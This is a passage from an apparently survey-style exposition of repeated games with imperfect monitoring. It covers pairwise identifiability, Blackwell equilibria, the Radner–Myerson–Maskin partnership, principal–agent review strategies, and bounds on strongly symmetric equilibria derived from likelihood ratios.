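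The corrected proof uses the duality theorem of linear programming. If no suitable transfers exist, the two players must have deviations that are profitable in total and whose effects on the signals, suitably weighted, offset each other. Pairwise identifiability allows this only if each player's deviations, taken separately, have no net effect on the signals. At least one player would then have a profitable deviation that did not affect the signals. No continuation payoffs could deter it, which contradicts the assumption that some do.

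With more than two players, it is enough to consider pairs. If transfers work between players 1 and 2 and between players 2 and 3, the players can combine them into a scheme for all three.

Transfers cannot help when the linear program puts all the weight on one player. To find player 1's highest payoff, for example, the program rules out any reward for player 1 after any signal. Player 1 doesn't need one, because player 1 is already choosing a best reply at the actions that maximize player 1's payoff. The other players' payoffs have no weight, so they can receive any rewards or punishments. To find player 1's lowest payoff, the Nash-threat versions use a stage-game equilibrium, where no player needs an incentive.

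These steps show that the linear program imposes no loss on the payoffs covered by the theorem. The transfers must also fit inside the set of equilibrium payoffs, whose boundary is curved. They fit at high δ because they are of order 1 − δ, and a smooth boundary is nearly straight over such short distances. Fudenberg and Levine's convergence proof uses the same argument.

A set with a sharp corner would not leave enough room for the transfers. The partnership's feasible payoffs have a corner at 2 each. If the average continuation payoff is below that corner by a distance of order 1 − δ, the room on either side is only twice that distance, so the room and the transfers shrink at the same rate. The proof therefore uses a set with a rounded boundary that comes close to the corner without including it, and patient partners can get as close as they like to 2 each.

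### When randomizing helps to identify a deviator

Pairwise full rank may fail when both partners work for certain but hold when one of them occasionally shirks. Suppose the partners see a single outcome that can be good, fair or bad:

| Who works | Good | Fair | Bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| One of them | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Neither | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

The outcome depends only on how many partners work. If both are supposed to work for certain, either partner's shirking has the same effect, and the stacked matrix has rank 2. Their best option is then to destroy value after a fair outcome, which lowers their joint payoff by 1, to 3.

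If player 2 works with probability 0.95 while player 1 works for certain, their deviations have different effects. If player 2 shirks instead of working, the chance of a fair outcome rises by 0.2 and that of a bad one by 0.1. If player 1 shirks, the increases are 0.19 and 0.11, because player 1's shirking sometimes coincides with player 2's. The rank is now 3, and the partners can use transfers that favour player 1 after a fair outcome and player 2 after a bad one. These transfers destroy no value, and the joint payoff is 3.9.

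The difference in effects is tiny, so the transfers must be large. Player 1's continuation payoff must be at least 200 higher after a fair outcome than after a bad one, in units of today's payoff. At δ = 0.999 this is 0.2 in average payoff. If player 2 works with probability 0.99, the joint payoff rises to 3.98, but the required gap rises to 1,000. As the partners become more patient, they can have player 2 shirk less often and get as close as they like to a joint payoff of 4.

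The mixed-action version of the theorem needs pairwise full rank at only one combination of actions. In the example, it holds when player 1 works and player 2 shirks. Pairwise full rank fails only where certain determinants are all zero. These determinants are polynomials in the probabilities with which players choose their actions, so if one is nonzero at one combination, it is nonzero at almost every combination. Mixed actions with pairwise full rank therefore exist arbitrarily close to any actions the players want to take, including both working for certain.

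A rank of |A₁| + |A₂| − 1 requires at least that many signals. That number is also enough generically, that is, for all but coincidental signal probabilities, because the distinct rows of the stacked matrix are then linearly independent. The 2005 memo states the generic requirement as |A₁| + |A₂|, one signal more than necessary. Two partners with two actions each need three signals, and two partners with ten effort levels each need 19. Pairwise identifiability is sufficient for efficiency but not necessary.

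### Equilibria that do not depend on the exact discount factor

In the example with three outcomes, player 2 must be exactly indifferent between working and shirking. Shirking gains 1 today, so the expected loss in later periods must equal that gain. The weight on later periods depends on δ, so transfers designed for δ = 0.999 generally fail at δ = 0.998.

In *Blackwell Equilibria in Repeated Games*, Cavounidis, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) ask which equilibria survive when nobody knows the discount factor exactly. In a Blackwell equilibrium, the same strategies are optimal at every discount factor above some threshold. The idea comes from a criterion David Blackwell introduced in 1962 for problems with a single decision-maker. The concept suits relationships of uncertain length, or firms that do not know future interest rates.

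They show that without public randomization, for almost all payoffs and signal probabilities, players in a Blackwell equilibrium must always choose either pure actions or an equilibrium of the stage game. If a player randomizes between two actions, both must give the same payoff at every δ in some interval. The difference between the two payoffs is a power series in δ, and a power series that is zero on an interval has only zero coefficients. The two actions must therefore give the same expected payoff in every period, including the current one. In the partnership, shirking always gives 1 more today, so no partner can randomize. In other games two actions may give the same payoff today, but they generally lead to different signals. Later play has to respond to the signals unless everyone is already choosing a best reply in the stage game, so the two actions would almost always give different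 payoffs in some later period.

The requirement removes the gains from occasional shirking. In the example with three outcomes, ordinary equilibria approach a joint payoff of 4, while Blackwell equilibria cannot exceed 3. But in the earlier two-signal example with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, which Cavounidis and colleagues also use, the partners lose only about 0.08.

Requiring a Blackwell equilibrium also rules out some punishments. In another of their examples, where actions are visible, player 2 can hold player 1 to a payoff of 1/2 by randomizing between two actions. One of these always gives player 2 a higher payoff in the current period, so player 2 cannot randomize between them in a Blackwell equilibrium. The harshest punishment in such an equilibrium leaves player 1 with 3/4.

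A folk theorem still holds, but it requires pairwise full rank for all combinations of pure actions and a technical condition that lets players use the signals in place of public randomization. Its lower limit on a player's payoff is the payoff from the player's worst stage-game equilibrium or from the harshest punishment with pure actions, whichever is lower. If players have public randomization and a separate signal for each player, individual full rank is enough, and they may randomize between some actions that give them the same payoff in the current period.

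The proof first builds strategies that work over a small range of discount factors, then extends them by having the players occasionally discard the record and start again. If they restart with probability 0.01 each period, a player with discount factor δ has the same incentives as a player with discount factor 0.99δ and no restarts. The original strategies therefore only need to work for discount factors between about 0.98 and 0.99 to cover every δ between 0.99 and 1.

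The partnership with separate signals meets all these conditions. The partners can raise the payment after a bad signal from 10/3 to 4, which makes working strictly better than shirking, so small changes in δ do not affect their choices. They can still get close to 2 each.

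## The partnership of Radner, Myerson and Maskin

In the two-signal partnership, a player either works or shirks. *An Example of a Repeated Partnership Game with Discounting* (Radner, Myerson and Maskin, 1986) studies partners who can choose any level of effort but still see only success or failure. Here too, the partners do not get close to efficiency, however patient they are. Unexpectedly, in the best equilibrium they never punish each other, and they lose value by working too hard.

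### The one-period game

Partner 1 chooses effort a₁ and partner 2 chooses effort a₂, each at least 0, and neither sees the other's choice. Their project succeeds with probability min(a₁ + a₂, 1). Each unit of effort therefore raises the chance of success by the same amount, whoever supplies it, until success is certain. A success is worth 1 to each partner and a failure is worth nothing. Effort aᵢ costs partner i an amount c·aᵢ², where the number c says how costly effort is. Partner i's expected payoff is

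min(a₁ + a₂, 1) − c·aᵢ².

At effort a, a partner's marginal cost of effort is 2ca and the marginal benefit to that partner is 1. In a single period, each partner therefore chooses the effort at which 2ca = 1, which is 1/(2c). The project then succeeds with probability 1/c, and each partner's expected payoff is 1/c − 1/(4c) = 3/(4c).

The same effort also brings the other partner a gain of 1, which the partner making the effort ignores. Counting both gains, each partner should raise effort until 2ca = 2, which gives a = 1/c. If c exceeds 2, success then has a probability of 2/c, which is less than 1, and each partner gets 2/c − 1/c = 1/c. The one-period equilibrium therefore gives them three quarters of the efficient payoff, whatever c is.

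With c = 2.8, each partner supplies effort 0.179 in the one-period equilibrium and gets a payoff of 0.268. If each supplied the efficient effort, 0.357, each would get a payoff of 0.357. Even then, the project would fail in 29% of periods.

### Why the best average limits what can follow it

Suppose the partners repeat the game with discount factor δ, and let V be the highest average of their two payoffs in any pure-strategy equilibrium (one without randomization). Radner and colleagues found an upper limit on V by looking only at the first period of the equilibrium that achieves it.

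Whether the first period ends in success or failure, the partners' play from then on is itself an equilibrium of the same repeated game, so the average of their continuation payoffs cannot exceed V. This is the rule against value creation in Fudenberg and Levine's linear program, with equal weights on the two partners.

The partners' efforts in the first period must also be best replies. Let gᵢ be the amount by which partner i's continuation payoff is higher after a success than after a failure, measured in units of today's payoff. A success is then worth 1 + gᵢ to partner i, who chooses effort

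aᵢ = (1 + gᵢ)/(2c),

as long as success is uncertain and 1 + gᵢ is not negative. To supply the efficient effort 1/c, partner i needs a bonus gᵢ of 1.

Transfers between the partners cannot provide these bonuses. The chance of success is the sum of the two efforts, (2 + g₁ + g₂)/(2c), which depends only on the sum of the bonuses. If one partner's gain is the other's loss, the bonuses sum to 0 and the chance of success stays at 1/c, as in the one-period equilibrium. With c = 2.8, a bonus of 0.5 for partner 1 and −0.5 for partner 2 changes their efforts to 0.268 and 0.089. Total effort is the same as before, but the total cost of effort is higher because partner 1 now supplies most of it, and the average payoff falls from 0.268 to 0.246.

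To raise total effort, the partners must therefore make their joint continuation payoff lower after a failure than after a success. They lose the least by using equal bonuses, which split the effort equally.

### Solving for the bound

Let p be the chance of success that the partners aim for. Each supplies effort p/2 and needs a bonus of cp − 1. If p is above 1/c this bonus is positive. The best they can do is to continue at V after a success and accept a loss of cp − 1 each after a failure, which happens with probability 1 − p. Their average payoff is then today's payoff minus the expected loss:

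V = (p − cp²/4) − (1 − p)(cp − 1) = 1 − cp + 3cp²/4.

The discount factor has dropped out because the bonus is in units of today's payoff.

As a function of p, this expression is U-shaped, so its highest value is at one end of the range. One end is p = 1/c, where the partners have no bonus and get the one-period payoff, 3/(4c). The other is p = 1, where success is certain and they get 1 − c/4. For c = 2.8 the possibilities in between are all worse:

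| Effort by each partner | Chance of success | Payoff today | Expected loss after failures | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.179 (one-period equilibrium) | 0.357 | 0.268 | 0 | 0.268 |
| 0.268 | 0.536 | 0.335 | 0.232 | 0.103 |
| 0.357 (efficient) | 0.714 | 0.357 | 0.286 | 0.071 |
| 0.446 | 0.893 | 0.335 | 0.161 | 0.174 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.300 | 0 | 0.300 |

If the partners tried to supply the efficient effort in every period, the penalties needed to sustain that effort would consume most of what they produced. They would do much better by playing the one-period equilibrium forever.

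Two other possibilities remain. The partners could reward failures instead of successes, but they would then work even less, and the average could not exceed 3/(4c). They could also use bonuses larger than they need to make success certain, but total effort above 1 is pointless. Supplying exactly 1 involves the least disutility when each partner contributes half, which again gives an average of 1 − c/4. An appendix to the 1986 article checks all the cases, including those in which one partner does nothing.

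V is therefore at most the larger of 3/(4c) and 1 − c/4. The second is larger when c is between 1 and 3, so for c between 2 and 3 no pure-strategy equilibrium at any δ below 1 gives the partners an average above 1 − c/4.

### Certain success and too much effort

With c = 2.8 the bound is 0.300, compared with an efficient payoff of 0.357. Sufficiently patient partners can reach the bound with a version of grim trigger in which each supplies effort 1/2 until the first failure, and both then play the one-period equilibrium forever.

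In the two-signal partnership, plain grim trigger gives very patient players almost nothing, because a bad outcome eventually occurs even if both work. In Radner, Myerson and Maskin's partnership, the project always succeeds when each partner exerts effort 1/2. A failure is therefore possible only if someone has shirked, and the partners never have to carry out their threat. Fudenberg, Levine and Takahashi later pointed out this exception to the loss that the linear program usually implies.

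The threat must still be large enough to deter a partner from working less. At effort 1/2, a partner who works slightly less saves 2c × 1/2 = c per unit of effort and loses 1 today, so the future loss after a failure must be at least c − 1, or 1.8 when c = 2.8. A drop in payoff from 0.300 to 0.268 in every later period is enough if δ is at least 4c/(3 + 3c), which is about 0.982. A higher δ does not raise the partners' payoff.

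The partners' loss comes from excess effort. Raising effort from 0.357 to 0.5 increases the chance of success from 0.714 to 1, which is worth 0.286 to each partner but costs each of them 0.343. They would be better off accepting some failures, except that they would then have to punish each other after failures even when both had been honest. Those punishments would reduce their payoffs by more than the excess effort does.

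The loss grows with the cost of effort until c reaches 3:

| Cost parameter c | One-period payoff | Highest equilibrium average | Efficient equal payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.375 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 2.5 | 0.300 | 0.375 | 0.400 |
| 2.8 | 0.268 | 0.300 | 0.357 |
| 3 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.333 |
| 4 | 0.188 | 0.188 | 0.250 |

At c = 2, efficient effort is 1/2 each and there is no loss. For c between 2 and 3, the loss, which is the gap between the last two columns, is (c − 2)²/(4c). From c = 3 onwards, certain success takes more effort than it is worth, and repeating the game does not raise the average payoff. The loss is 1/(4c) in this range, so it falls as c rises.

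### Unequal efficient payoffs

So far the comparison has been with an equal split. The partners can also be efficient when one works more than the other, and their average payoff is then lower than 1/c. A bound on the average might therefore not rule out some very unequal efficient payoffs.

We can find these payoffs by maximizing a weighted sum of the partners' payoffs, with positive weights λ₁ and λ₂ that add up to 1. The sum is highest when partner i supplies effort 1/(2cλᵢ), so the partner with the smaller weight works more. Partner 1's payoff falls to 0, the least that partner could accept, when λ₁ = 1/3. Partner 2 then gets 27/(16c), and the average of the two payoffs is 27/(32c). If c is above 9/4, this is the lowest average of any efficient pair in which neither payoff is negative.

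With c = 2.8, for example, partner 1 supplies effort 0.536 and gets 0, while partner 2 supplies 0.268 and gets 0.603. Their average payoff is 0.301, just above the bound of 0.300, so even the most unequal efficient payoffs cannot be attained.

1 − c/4 is below 27/(32c) when c is above 2 + √(5/8), or about 2.79. Radner and colleagues concluded that, for c between this number and 3, a single straight line separates all equilibrium payoffs from all efficient ones for every δ below 1. They called such equilibria uniformly inefficient. The separation also holds for larger c, where the partners cannot improve on the one-period average.

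Just below 2.79, their argument no longer excludes the most unequal efficient payoffs, because it uses only the simple average. The linear program with unequal weights does exclude them. To supply the efficient effort for weights λ₁ and λ₂, partner i needs a bonus of 1/λᵢ − 1. The weighted sum of the two bonuses is

λ₁(1/λ₁ − 1) + λ₂(1/λ₂ − 1) = 1,

whatever the weights. The partners must therefore destroy one unit of weighted value after each failure. If c is above 9/4, failures do happen at all efficient efforts that leave neither partner with a negative payoff. The partners could change their efforts slightly, but the loss would be almost the same, and larger changes would themselves be inefficient. So for any c above 9/4, no perfect public equilibrium comes close to any of these efficient payoffs.

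### Pure and mixed strategies

The proof in the 1986 article covers pure strategies. Radner and colleagues wrote that the result extends to mixed strategies, but omitted the argument because it was long.

Randomization complicates the step from one period to the next. When the partners use pure strategies, each knows what effort the other is supposed to have supplied, and only the outcome affects what happens next, so play after a success is an equilibrium of the original game. But suppose partner 1 randomizes between two efforts and later behaves differently depending on which one was chosen. After a success, partner 1 knows which effort it was, while partner 2 can only guess. The partners are no longer in the same position as at the start, so V does not obviously limit what they can get.

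This difficulty does not arise if both partners use public strategies. Partner i then chooses an effort given fixed continuation payoffs after success and failure. Since the chance of success rises with effort at a constant or falling rate and the cost of effort rises at an increasing rate, exactly one effort is best, even if the other partner randomizes. (If partner i prefers failure overall, that effort is 0.) Neither partner can therefore randomize, so every perfect public equilibrium of this game uses pure actions and the bound applies. The longer argument is needed only when randomization is combined with private memory.

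### Too few outcomes

In an organization, poor results may be due to any of several people or to bad luck. Radner (1989), in *Dynamic Games in Organization Theory*, borrowed the statistical term "confounding" for this problem. In the 1986 game the confounding is complete, because withholding a unit of effort has the same effect on the outcome whoever does it.

Pairwise identifiability therefore fails, as it does in the two-signal partnership, because two outcomes are too few to tell the partners' deviations apart.

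A different division of the proceeds would not help either. If the partners share the total value of 2 from a success unequally, or agree that one pays the other after a failure, they are transferring value between them in another way. This changes who works more but not their total effort. Radner considers the inefficiency result quite strong because it holds for every sharing rule as well as every discount factor.

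With at least three levels of output, a sharing rule can sometimes solve the problem within a single period. Radner describes joint work with Steven Williams on risk-neutral partners. For almost all output probabilities and effort costs, some rule satisfies the basic conditions for making efficient effort an equilibrium while paying out exactly what the partners produce. Under further conditions, efficient effort is an equilibrium. The rule relies on differences in how the partners' efforts affect output, so it generally does not exist when the partners are interchangeable. Surprisingly, even if more effort always makes higher output more likely, at least two partners' payments must fail to rise with output over part of the range.

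### The jump at no discounting

The bound holds for every δ below 1, however close to 1. It fails when the partners do not discount and care only about their long-run average payoff. Radner (1986), in *Repeated Partnership Games with Imperfect Monitoring and No Discounting*, showed that such partners can sustain efficient effort even though they still see only outcomes. The result requires a convexity condition and applies to efficient payoffs that improve on the one-period equilibrium.

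With c = 2.8, the highest average payoff therefore jumps from 0.300 to 0.357 when discounting disappears. Radner and colleagues contrast this with two-player games in which actions are visible, where there is no such jump because, by the folk theorem, patient players can get close to efficiency even with discounting.

Partners who do not discount can detect persistent shirking from a long record of outcomes. The project succeeds in 71.4% of periods on average if both supply efficient effort, but in only 53.6% if one of them always supplies the one-period effort instead. Over 10,000 periods, the success rate of honest partners is almost never more than two percentage points from 71.4%, so a test based on that rate produces very few false accusations. The partners cannot tell who shirked, but they can punish both after a failed test because honest partners so rarely fail it.

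Such a test overlooks a partner who shirks only occasionally, but this does no harm if nobody discounts. In their article on short-lived players, Fudenberg and colleagues explain that under time averaging, what happens in a finite number of periods does not affect payoffs. A partner gains nothing by shirking for a thousand periods and then working forever, so the others do not have to deter it. A finite number of mistaken punishments does not lower the partners' payoffs either.

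A partner with δ below 1, however close to 1, gains a little by shirking today. The partners therefore need a bonus in every period in which they want efficient effort, and in this game two bonuses can both be positive only if value is destroyed after a failure. They could delay the punishment until the end of a long review, but their expected future payoffs would still have to fall as soon as a failure occurred. In the table for c = 2.8, the expected loss is 0.286 per period, whatever δ is.

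The time-average result is therefore a poor guide to how well very patient partners would do, because it applies to partners who would not give up anything to improve their payoffs over the next million periods.

### When only one player's effort is hidden

A year earlier, Radner (1985), in *Repeated Principal-Agent Games with Discounting*, had obtained a more favourable result for a related game. In this game one person, the agent, works on behalf of another, the principal, as a manager does for the owner of a firm. Radner proved that patient players can get as close as they like to efficient payoffs that both prefer to the one-period equilibrium. The principal sees only whether the agent succeeded, which is as noisy a signal as the outcome in the partnership. But the agent sees what the principal offers and pays, so only the agent's action is hidden.

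Making partner 2's effort visible in the 1986 game illustrates the effect. Partner 1 still needs a bonus of 1 to supply the efficient effort. With c = 2.8, the partners can raise partner 1's continuation payoff by 0.286 after a success, lower it by 0.714 after a failure, and make the opposite changes for partner 2. These transfers average zero and leave the partners' total continuation payoff unchanged. They also make a success worth nothing to partner 2, who would therefore supply no effort if it were hidden. Because partner 2's effort is visible, the threat of punishment is enough to prevent this.

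A rank count confirms this. Suppose each partner chooses between the efficient effort, 0.357, and the one-period effort, 0.179. The public signal consists of partner 2's effort and the outcome:

| | High effort by 2, success | High effort by 2, failure | Low effort by 2, success | Low effort by 2, failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Both efficient** | 0.714 | 0.286 | 0 | 0 |
| **Only partner 1 low** | 0.536 | 0.464 | 0 | 0 |
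| **Only partner 2 low** | 0 | 0 | 0.536 | 0.464 |

Each partner's matrix has rank 2 and the stacked matrix has rank 3, as pairwise identifiability requires. If partner 2's effort were hidden, the last two rows of the stacked matrix would be identical and its rank would be 2.

The same rank count holds for a principal with any number m of pay offers. Since both players see the offer, each offer produces different signals, so the principal's matrix has rank m. The agent's matrix has rank 2, and the stacked matrix has rank m + 1, which is again one less than the sum of the two ranks. In the extreme case, which Radner describes as a partnership in which one partner takes no action, the principal does nothing that affects the signal. The ranks are then 1 for the principal, 2 for the agent and 2 for the stacked matrix. Fudenberg and colleagues include principal–agent games among the applications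 of their folk theorem.

Radner, Myerson and Maskin explained the difference informally in 1986. If the others can see a player's action, the threat of punishment is enough to deter a deviation. A player whose action is hidden will sometimes be punished because of bad luck, and so must also be rewarded after good outcomes to keep the average payoff the same. If only one player needs rewards, they can come out of the other player's payoff. If both need rewards at the same time, both payoffs must rise above their averages, which is impossible if those averages are already efficient.

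### Review strategies

The equilibria in the 1985 article do not use transfers after each outcome. In Radner's main example, the agent is risk-averse and the principal is risk-neutral. An efficient arrangement therefore pays the agent a fixed wage, but in a single period that wage gives the agent no reason to work. When the game is repeated, the principal can pay the fixed wage for a long time and check the results later.

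The principal pays the wage for R periods and then counts the successes. If efficient effort succeeds with probability â, the agent passes with at least Râ − B successes, where B is a margin for bad luck. An agent who passes starts a new review. After a failed review, both players return to the one-period equilibrium for a number of periods proportional to R, and then start a new review.

Radner lets the margin B grow faster than the square root of R but more slowly than R itself. The typical effect of luck on the number of successes grows only with the square root, so an honest agent becomes less and less likely to fail. The slack per period also shrinks. Suppose â is 1/2 and B is R to the power 0.6:

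| Length of review R | Margin B | Margin per period | Chance that an honest agent fails, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 16 | 16% | 10% |
| 10,000 | 251 | 2.5% | 4% |
| 1,000,000 | 3,981 | 0.4% | 1.6% |

The last column gives upper bounds from Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a random total strays far from its mean. The true chances are much smaller. For any length of review, players with discount factors close enough to 1 care little about when in the review a payoff arrives. The agent could always choose to work honestly, so the agent's best plan must be at least as good for the agent as honest work. Radner uses this to show that the agent rarely fails.

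The quota also transfers value from the agent to the principal without any payment. After a failure early in the review, the agent has more successes left to produce, which takes more effort and benefits the principal. Partners who share a quota cannot transfer value this way, because the extra successes would benefit both of them and neither could count on the other to produce them.

The principal may be tempted to end a review early, for example when the agent has already met the quota and is likely to stop working. The agent detects this deviation at once from the wage and responds by returning to one-period behaviour for a long time.

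Review strategies are not the best equilibria at a given δ. An agent who has met the quota has no reason to keep working, and neither does one who has fallen too far behind to reach it. Radner suggested giving the agent a share of any successes above the quota and making the penalty longer when the shortfall is larger, but he did not establish whether these changes would lead to the best equilibrium. The changes are not needed to approach efficiency, because the loss from simple reviews disappears as the players become more patient.

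## Strongly symmetric equilibria and the cost of false alarms

Radner's principal and agent get close to efficiency because they have different roles, so one can make up the other's losses. Many models of cartels and teams rule this out by assuming that all players always behave alike. In a strongly symmetric equilibrium (SSE), all players take the same action after every public history, including after deviations. This definition applies only if the players have the same actions and swapping their actions swaps their payoffs, as in the partnership.

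Strong symmetry requires both partners to take the same action after every history, even histories in which only one of them shirked. Suppose actions are visible and both partners play tit-for-tat, in which each does whatever the other did last period. If only player 1 shirks today, player 1 works tomorrow while player 2 shirks, so tit-for-tat is not strongly symmetric even though both use the same strategy. Grim trigger is strongly symmetric because both partners shirk after anyone has shirked.

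Players who always act alike must expect the same payoff as each other from any point on. They therefore cannot transfer value among themselves, so their incentives must come entirely from destroying it.

### Two continuation payoffs are enough

An SSE gives every player the same payoff, so a single number describes its payoff profile. With public randomization, the possible payoffs form an interval. In the partnership, this interval runs from 0 to a maximum of v.

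At δ = 0.9, the continuation payoff must be at least 0.37 lower after a bad outcome than after a good one. If v is 5/3, the partners can continue at 1.67 after a good outcome and use a lottery after a bad one, continuing at 1.67 with probability 0.778 and dropping to 0 with probability 0.222. The lottery is worth 1.30 on average. A partner deciding whether to work cares only about that average, so the incentive is the same as if the partners continued at exactly 1.30. The lottery is simpler because continuing at 1.30 would require a strategy that delivers exactly that payoff, with its own continuation payoffs after each later outcome.

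The partners can replace any continuation payoff between the worst and the best in this way. Abreu and colleagues called this the bang-bang property in their 1990 article, after the control theory term for controls that switch between extremes. The property first appeared in a cartel model in *Optimal cartel equilibria with imperfect monitoring* (1986), where Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti found an optimal symmetric equilibrium in which firms only ever produce one of two quantities. Two sets of prices determine when the firms switch. They need no lottery because the price varies continuously, so they can get the right probability of punishment by choosing which prices trigger it.

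### A forgiving trigger strategy

To find the best SSE of the two-signal partnership, we therefore need to consider only two modes of play. Both partners start by working and continue as long as the outcome is good. After a bad outcome they forgive with probability φ and go on working. Otherwise they shirk forever. Wolitzky calls this tolerant grim trigger.

A higher φ makes cooperation last longer but weakens the reason to work, so the best φ makes shirking just unprofitable. Shirking gains 1 today, with weight 1 − δ. It also raises the chance of a bad outcome by p − q, and a bad outcome costs (1 − φ)v on average. The gain and the cost balance when

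δ(p − q)(1 − φ)v = 1 − δ.

Honest partners face the same punishment with probability 1 − p in each period. Their payoff is

v = (1 − δ)2 + δv − δ(1 − p)(1 − φ)v.

The last term is the expected loss from punishment. By the first equation it equals (1 − δ)(1 − p)/(p − q), so

v = 2 − (1 − p)/(p − q) = 2 − 0.1/0.3 = 5/3.

The discount factor has dropped out of the payoff but still determines how often the partners forgive. With these numbers, φ = 1 − 2(1 − δ)/δ:

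| Discount factor δ | Probability of forgiving a bad outcome | Average number of periods before cooperation ends | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/3 | 0 | 10 | 1.67 |
| 0.9 | 0.778 | 45 | 1.67 |
| 0.99 | 0.980 | 495 | 1.67 |
| 0.999 | 0.998 | 4,995 | 1.67 |

At δ = 2/3 the partners can cooperate only by playing grim trigger, with no forgiveness, and at any lower δ they cannot cooperate at all. More patient partners forgive more and cooperate for longer, but their average payoff is no higher. In every row, periods of cooperation carry five sixths of the weight in the average payoff, and the periods that follow carry one sixth.

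Wolitzky notes that the partners could also shirk for a limited time instead of risking permanent shirking, and this version makes the loss easier to see. When δ is close to 1, the punishment has to last slightly more than two periods on average. A bad outcome occurs after ten periods of work on average, so the partners work in about ten of every twelve periods, and their average payoff is about 2 × 10/12 = 5/3. More patience would not let them shorten the punishment much, because shirking for less than two periods on average would reduce a deviator's payoff too little to deter the deviation.

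The payoff of 5/3 each is half of the joint bound of 10/3 that applies to all perfect public equilibria. Requiring the partners to act alike therefore does not lower the highest equal payoff they can reach in this partnership, since the signal already prevents them from using transfers. It does rule out unequal payoffs. An SSE also allows both partners to randomize with the same probabilities, but with these numbers randomizing does not raise the highest payoff.

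### The likelihood-ratio formula

*Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships* (Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce, 1991) gives a formula for the best symmetric payoff that also covers richer signals. We can think of the players as running a test each period and punishing everyone when the group fails it. Let α be the probability that an honest group fails. If one player deviates, the probability rises to Lα, where L is the test's likelihood ratio. In the partnership, α is 0.1 and L is 0.4/0.1 = 4.

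Let D be what each player loses after a failed test, in units of today's payoff. A deviation raises the expected loss by (L − 1)αD, and this must be at least g, the gain from deviating. Honest players lose αD on average, so their loss is at least g/(L − 1). If π is the payoff when everyone cooperates, the best payoff is

v = π − g/(L − 1).

With π = 2, g = 1 and L = 4, the formula again gives 5/3. It applies when players are patient enough for the required punishment to be available.

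The false-alarm rate α does not appear. If honest players fail ten times less often but the likelihood ratio stays the same, the players need a punishment ten times as harsh, and the expected loss is unchanged. Only a test that distinguishes better between honest and dishonest groups reduces the loss:

| Likelihood ratio L | Expected loss | Best symmetric payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
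| 4 | 0.33 | 1.67 |
| 11 | 0.1 | 1.9 |
| 101 | 0.01 | 1.99 |

The first row corresponds to the noisy partnership that Karabegovic studied.

Patient players should punish only after the signals with the highest likelihood ratio, which are not always the worst outcomes. In the earlier partnership with good, fair and bad outcomes, one partner's shirking triples the chance of a fair outcome but only doubles that of a bad one. Punishing only after fair outcomes lowers each partner's payoff by 0.5. Punishing after bad outcomes as well detects shirking more often, but it lowers each partner's payoff by 0.67.

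### Signals that are rare but revealing

If some outcomes are almost conclusive evidence of a deviation, the loss can nearly disappear. Suppose the partners see a number, such as monthly revenue, that follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. If one of them shirks, the mean falls by 1. The partners punish when revenue is more than a certain distance below the mean for honest partners:

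| Distance below the honest mean | Chance that honest partners fail | Likelihood ratio | Best payoff with this test | Lowest δ at which it works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.9% | 3.2 | 1.54 | 0.66 |
| 2 | 2.3% | 7.0 | 1.83 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.13% | 16.9 | 1.94 | 0.96 |
| 4 | 0.003% | 42.6 | 1.98 | 0.997 |

A lower threshold triggers punishment so rarely that it deters shirking only if the partners care a great deal about the future. But when it does trigger punishment, the outcome is much stronger evidence of shirking than under a higher threshold. The likelihood ratio of a normal distribution grows without limit in the lower tail, so as δ approaches 1 the partners can keep lowering the threshold and bring their payoffs as close as they like to 2 each. They don't need to act differently from each other or know who shirked.

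This depends more on the shape of the tail than on how noisy the signal is overall. Suppose revenue has the same mean and standard deviation but follows a Laplace distribution, which has fatter tails. The likelihood ratio then never exceeds 4.1, so the partners cannot get more than 1.68 each, however patient they are. Extreme outcomes are more common under this distribution even when everyone works, so they are weaker evidence of shirking.

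If there are finitely many signals and each can occur when everyone cooperates, the likelihood ratio has a maximum. Kim and Obara (2023) work with finitely many signals in *Asymptotic Value of Monitoring Structures in Stochastic Games* and remark that no folk theorem holds in SSE. But L is infinite if some signal occurs only after a deviation, as failure does in Radner, Myerson and Maskin's partnership when cooperation guarantees success.

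### How better signals enlarge the equilibrium set

Suppose the partners rely on a report of the outcome, and the report is wrong one time in ten. The probability of a bad report is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18 if both work and 0.42 if one shirks. These errors lower the likelihood ratio from 4 to 2.33 and the best symmetric payoff from 1.67 to 1.25.

The original outcome is more informative than the report in Blackwell's sense, because one can produce the report from the outcome by adding random errors that do not depend on anyone's effort. *The Use of Information in Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring* (Kandori 1992) proves that improving the signal in this sense never removes any equilibrium payoffs and can add new ones. The theorem covers pure-strategy equilibria at any discount factor.

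Partners who see the true outcome can add the errors themselves. They could use public randomization to treat a good outcome as bad, or a bad one as good, with probability 0.1. They can then achieve with the outcome whatever they could achieve with the report. They don't need to add the errors, though, because the proof makes each new continuation payoff an average of old ones, which gives the same incentives.

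Blackwell's comparison leaves many pairs of signals unranked. Suppose the partners see the result of a random inspection in one period in ten on average, and nothing in the other periods, instead of seeing the outcome every period. The inspection finds a problem with probability 0.05 if both work, 0.4 if one does and 0.75 if neither does. An inspection is more informative than the ordinary outcome when it takes place, but neither arrangement is better than the other in Blackwell's sense.

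Very patient partners prefer the inspections. The likelihood ratio is 8, so they can get 2 − 1/7, or about 1.86, compared with 1.67 for partners who see the ordinary outcome. But they need a δ of about 0.94, because a shirker is much less likely to trigger punishment in any one period. At δ = 0.8 they cannot cooperate at all, while partners who see the ordinary outcome still get 1.67.

Kim and Obara built on this idea with a more general comparison called weighted garbling. In effect, sufficiently patient players can ignore periods with poor information and wait for better evidence. Kim and Obara proved that the limiting set of perfect public equilibrium payoffs grows when signals improve by this comparison, and obtained a similar result for SSE.

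The SSE result is useful because better signals can still help players who always act alike after the folk theorem holds, when very patient players who may use unequal roles have nothing left to gain from better monitoring. False alarms still lower the payoffs of players who always act alike, so a higher likelihood ratio raises those payoffs. Kim and Obara's results also cover stochastic games, in which conditions such as market demand change from period to period. In these games, a better signal in Blackwell's sense can shrink the set of equilibrium payoffs at a fixed δ, but not in the limit.

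### A loss caused by symmetry alone

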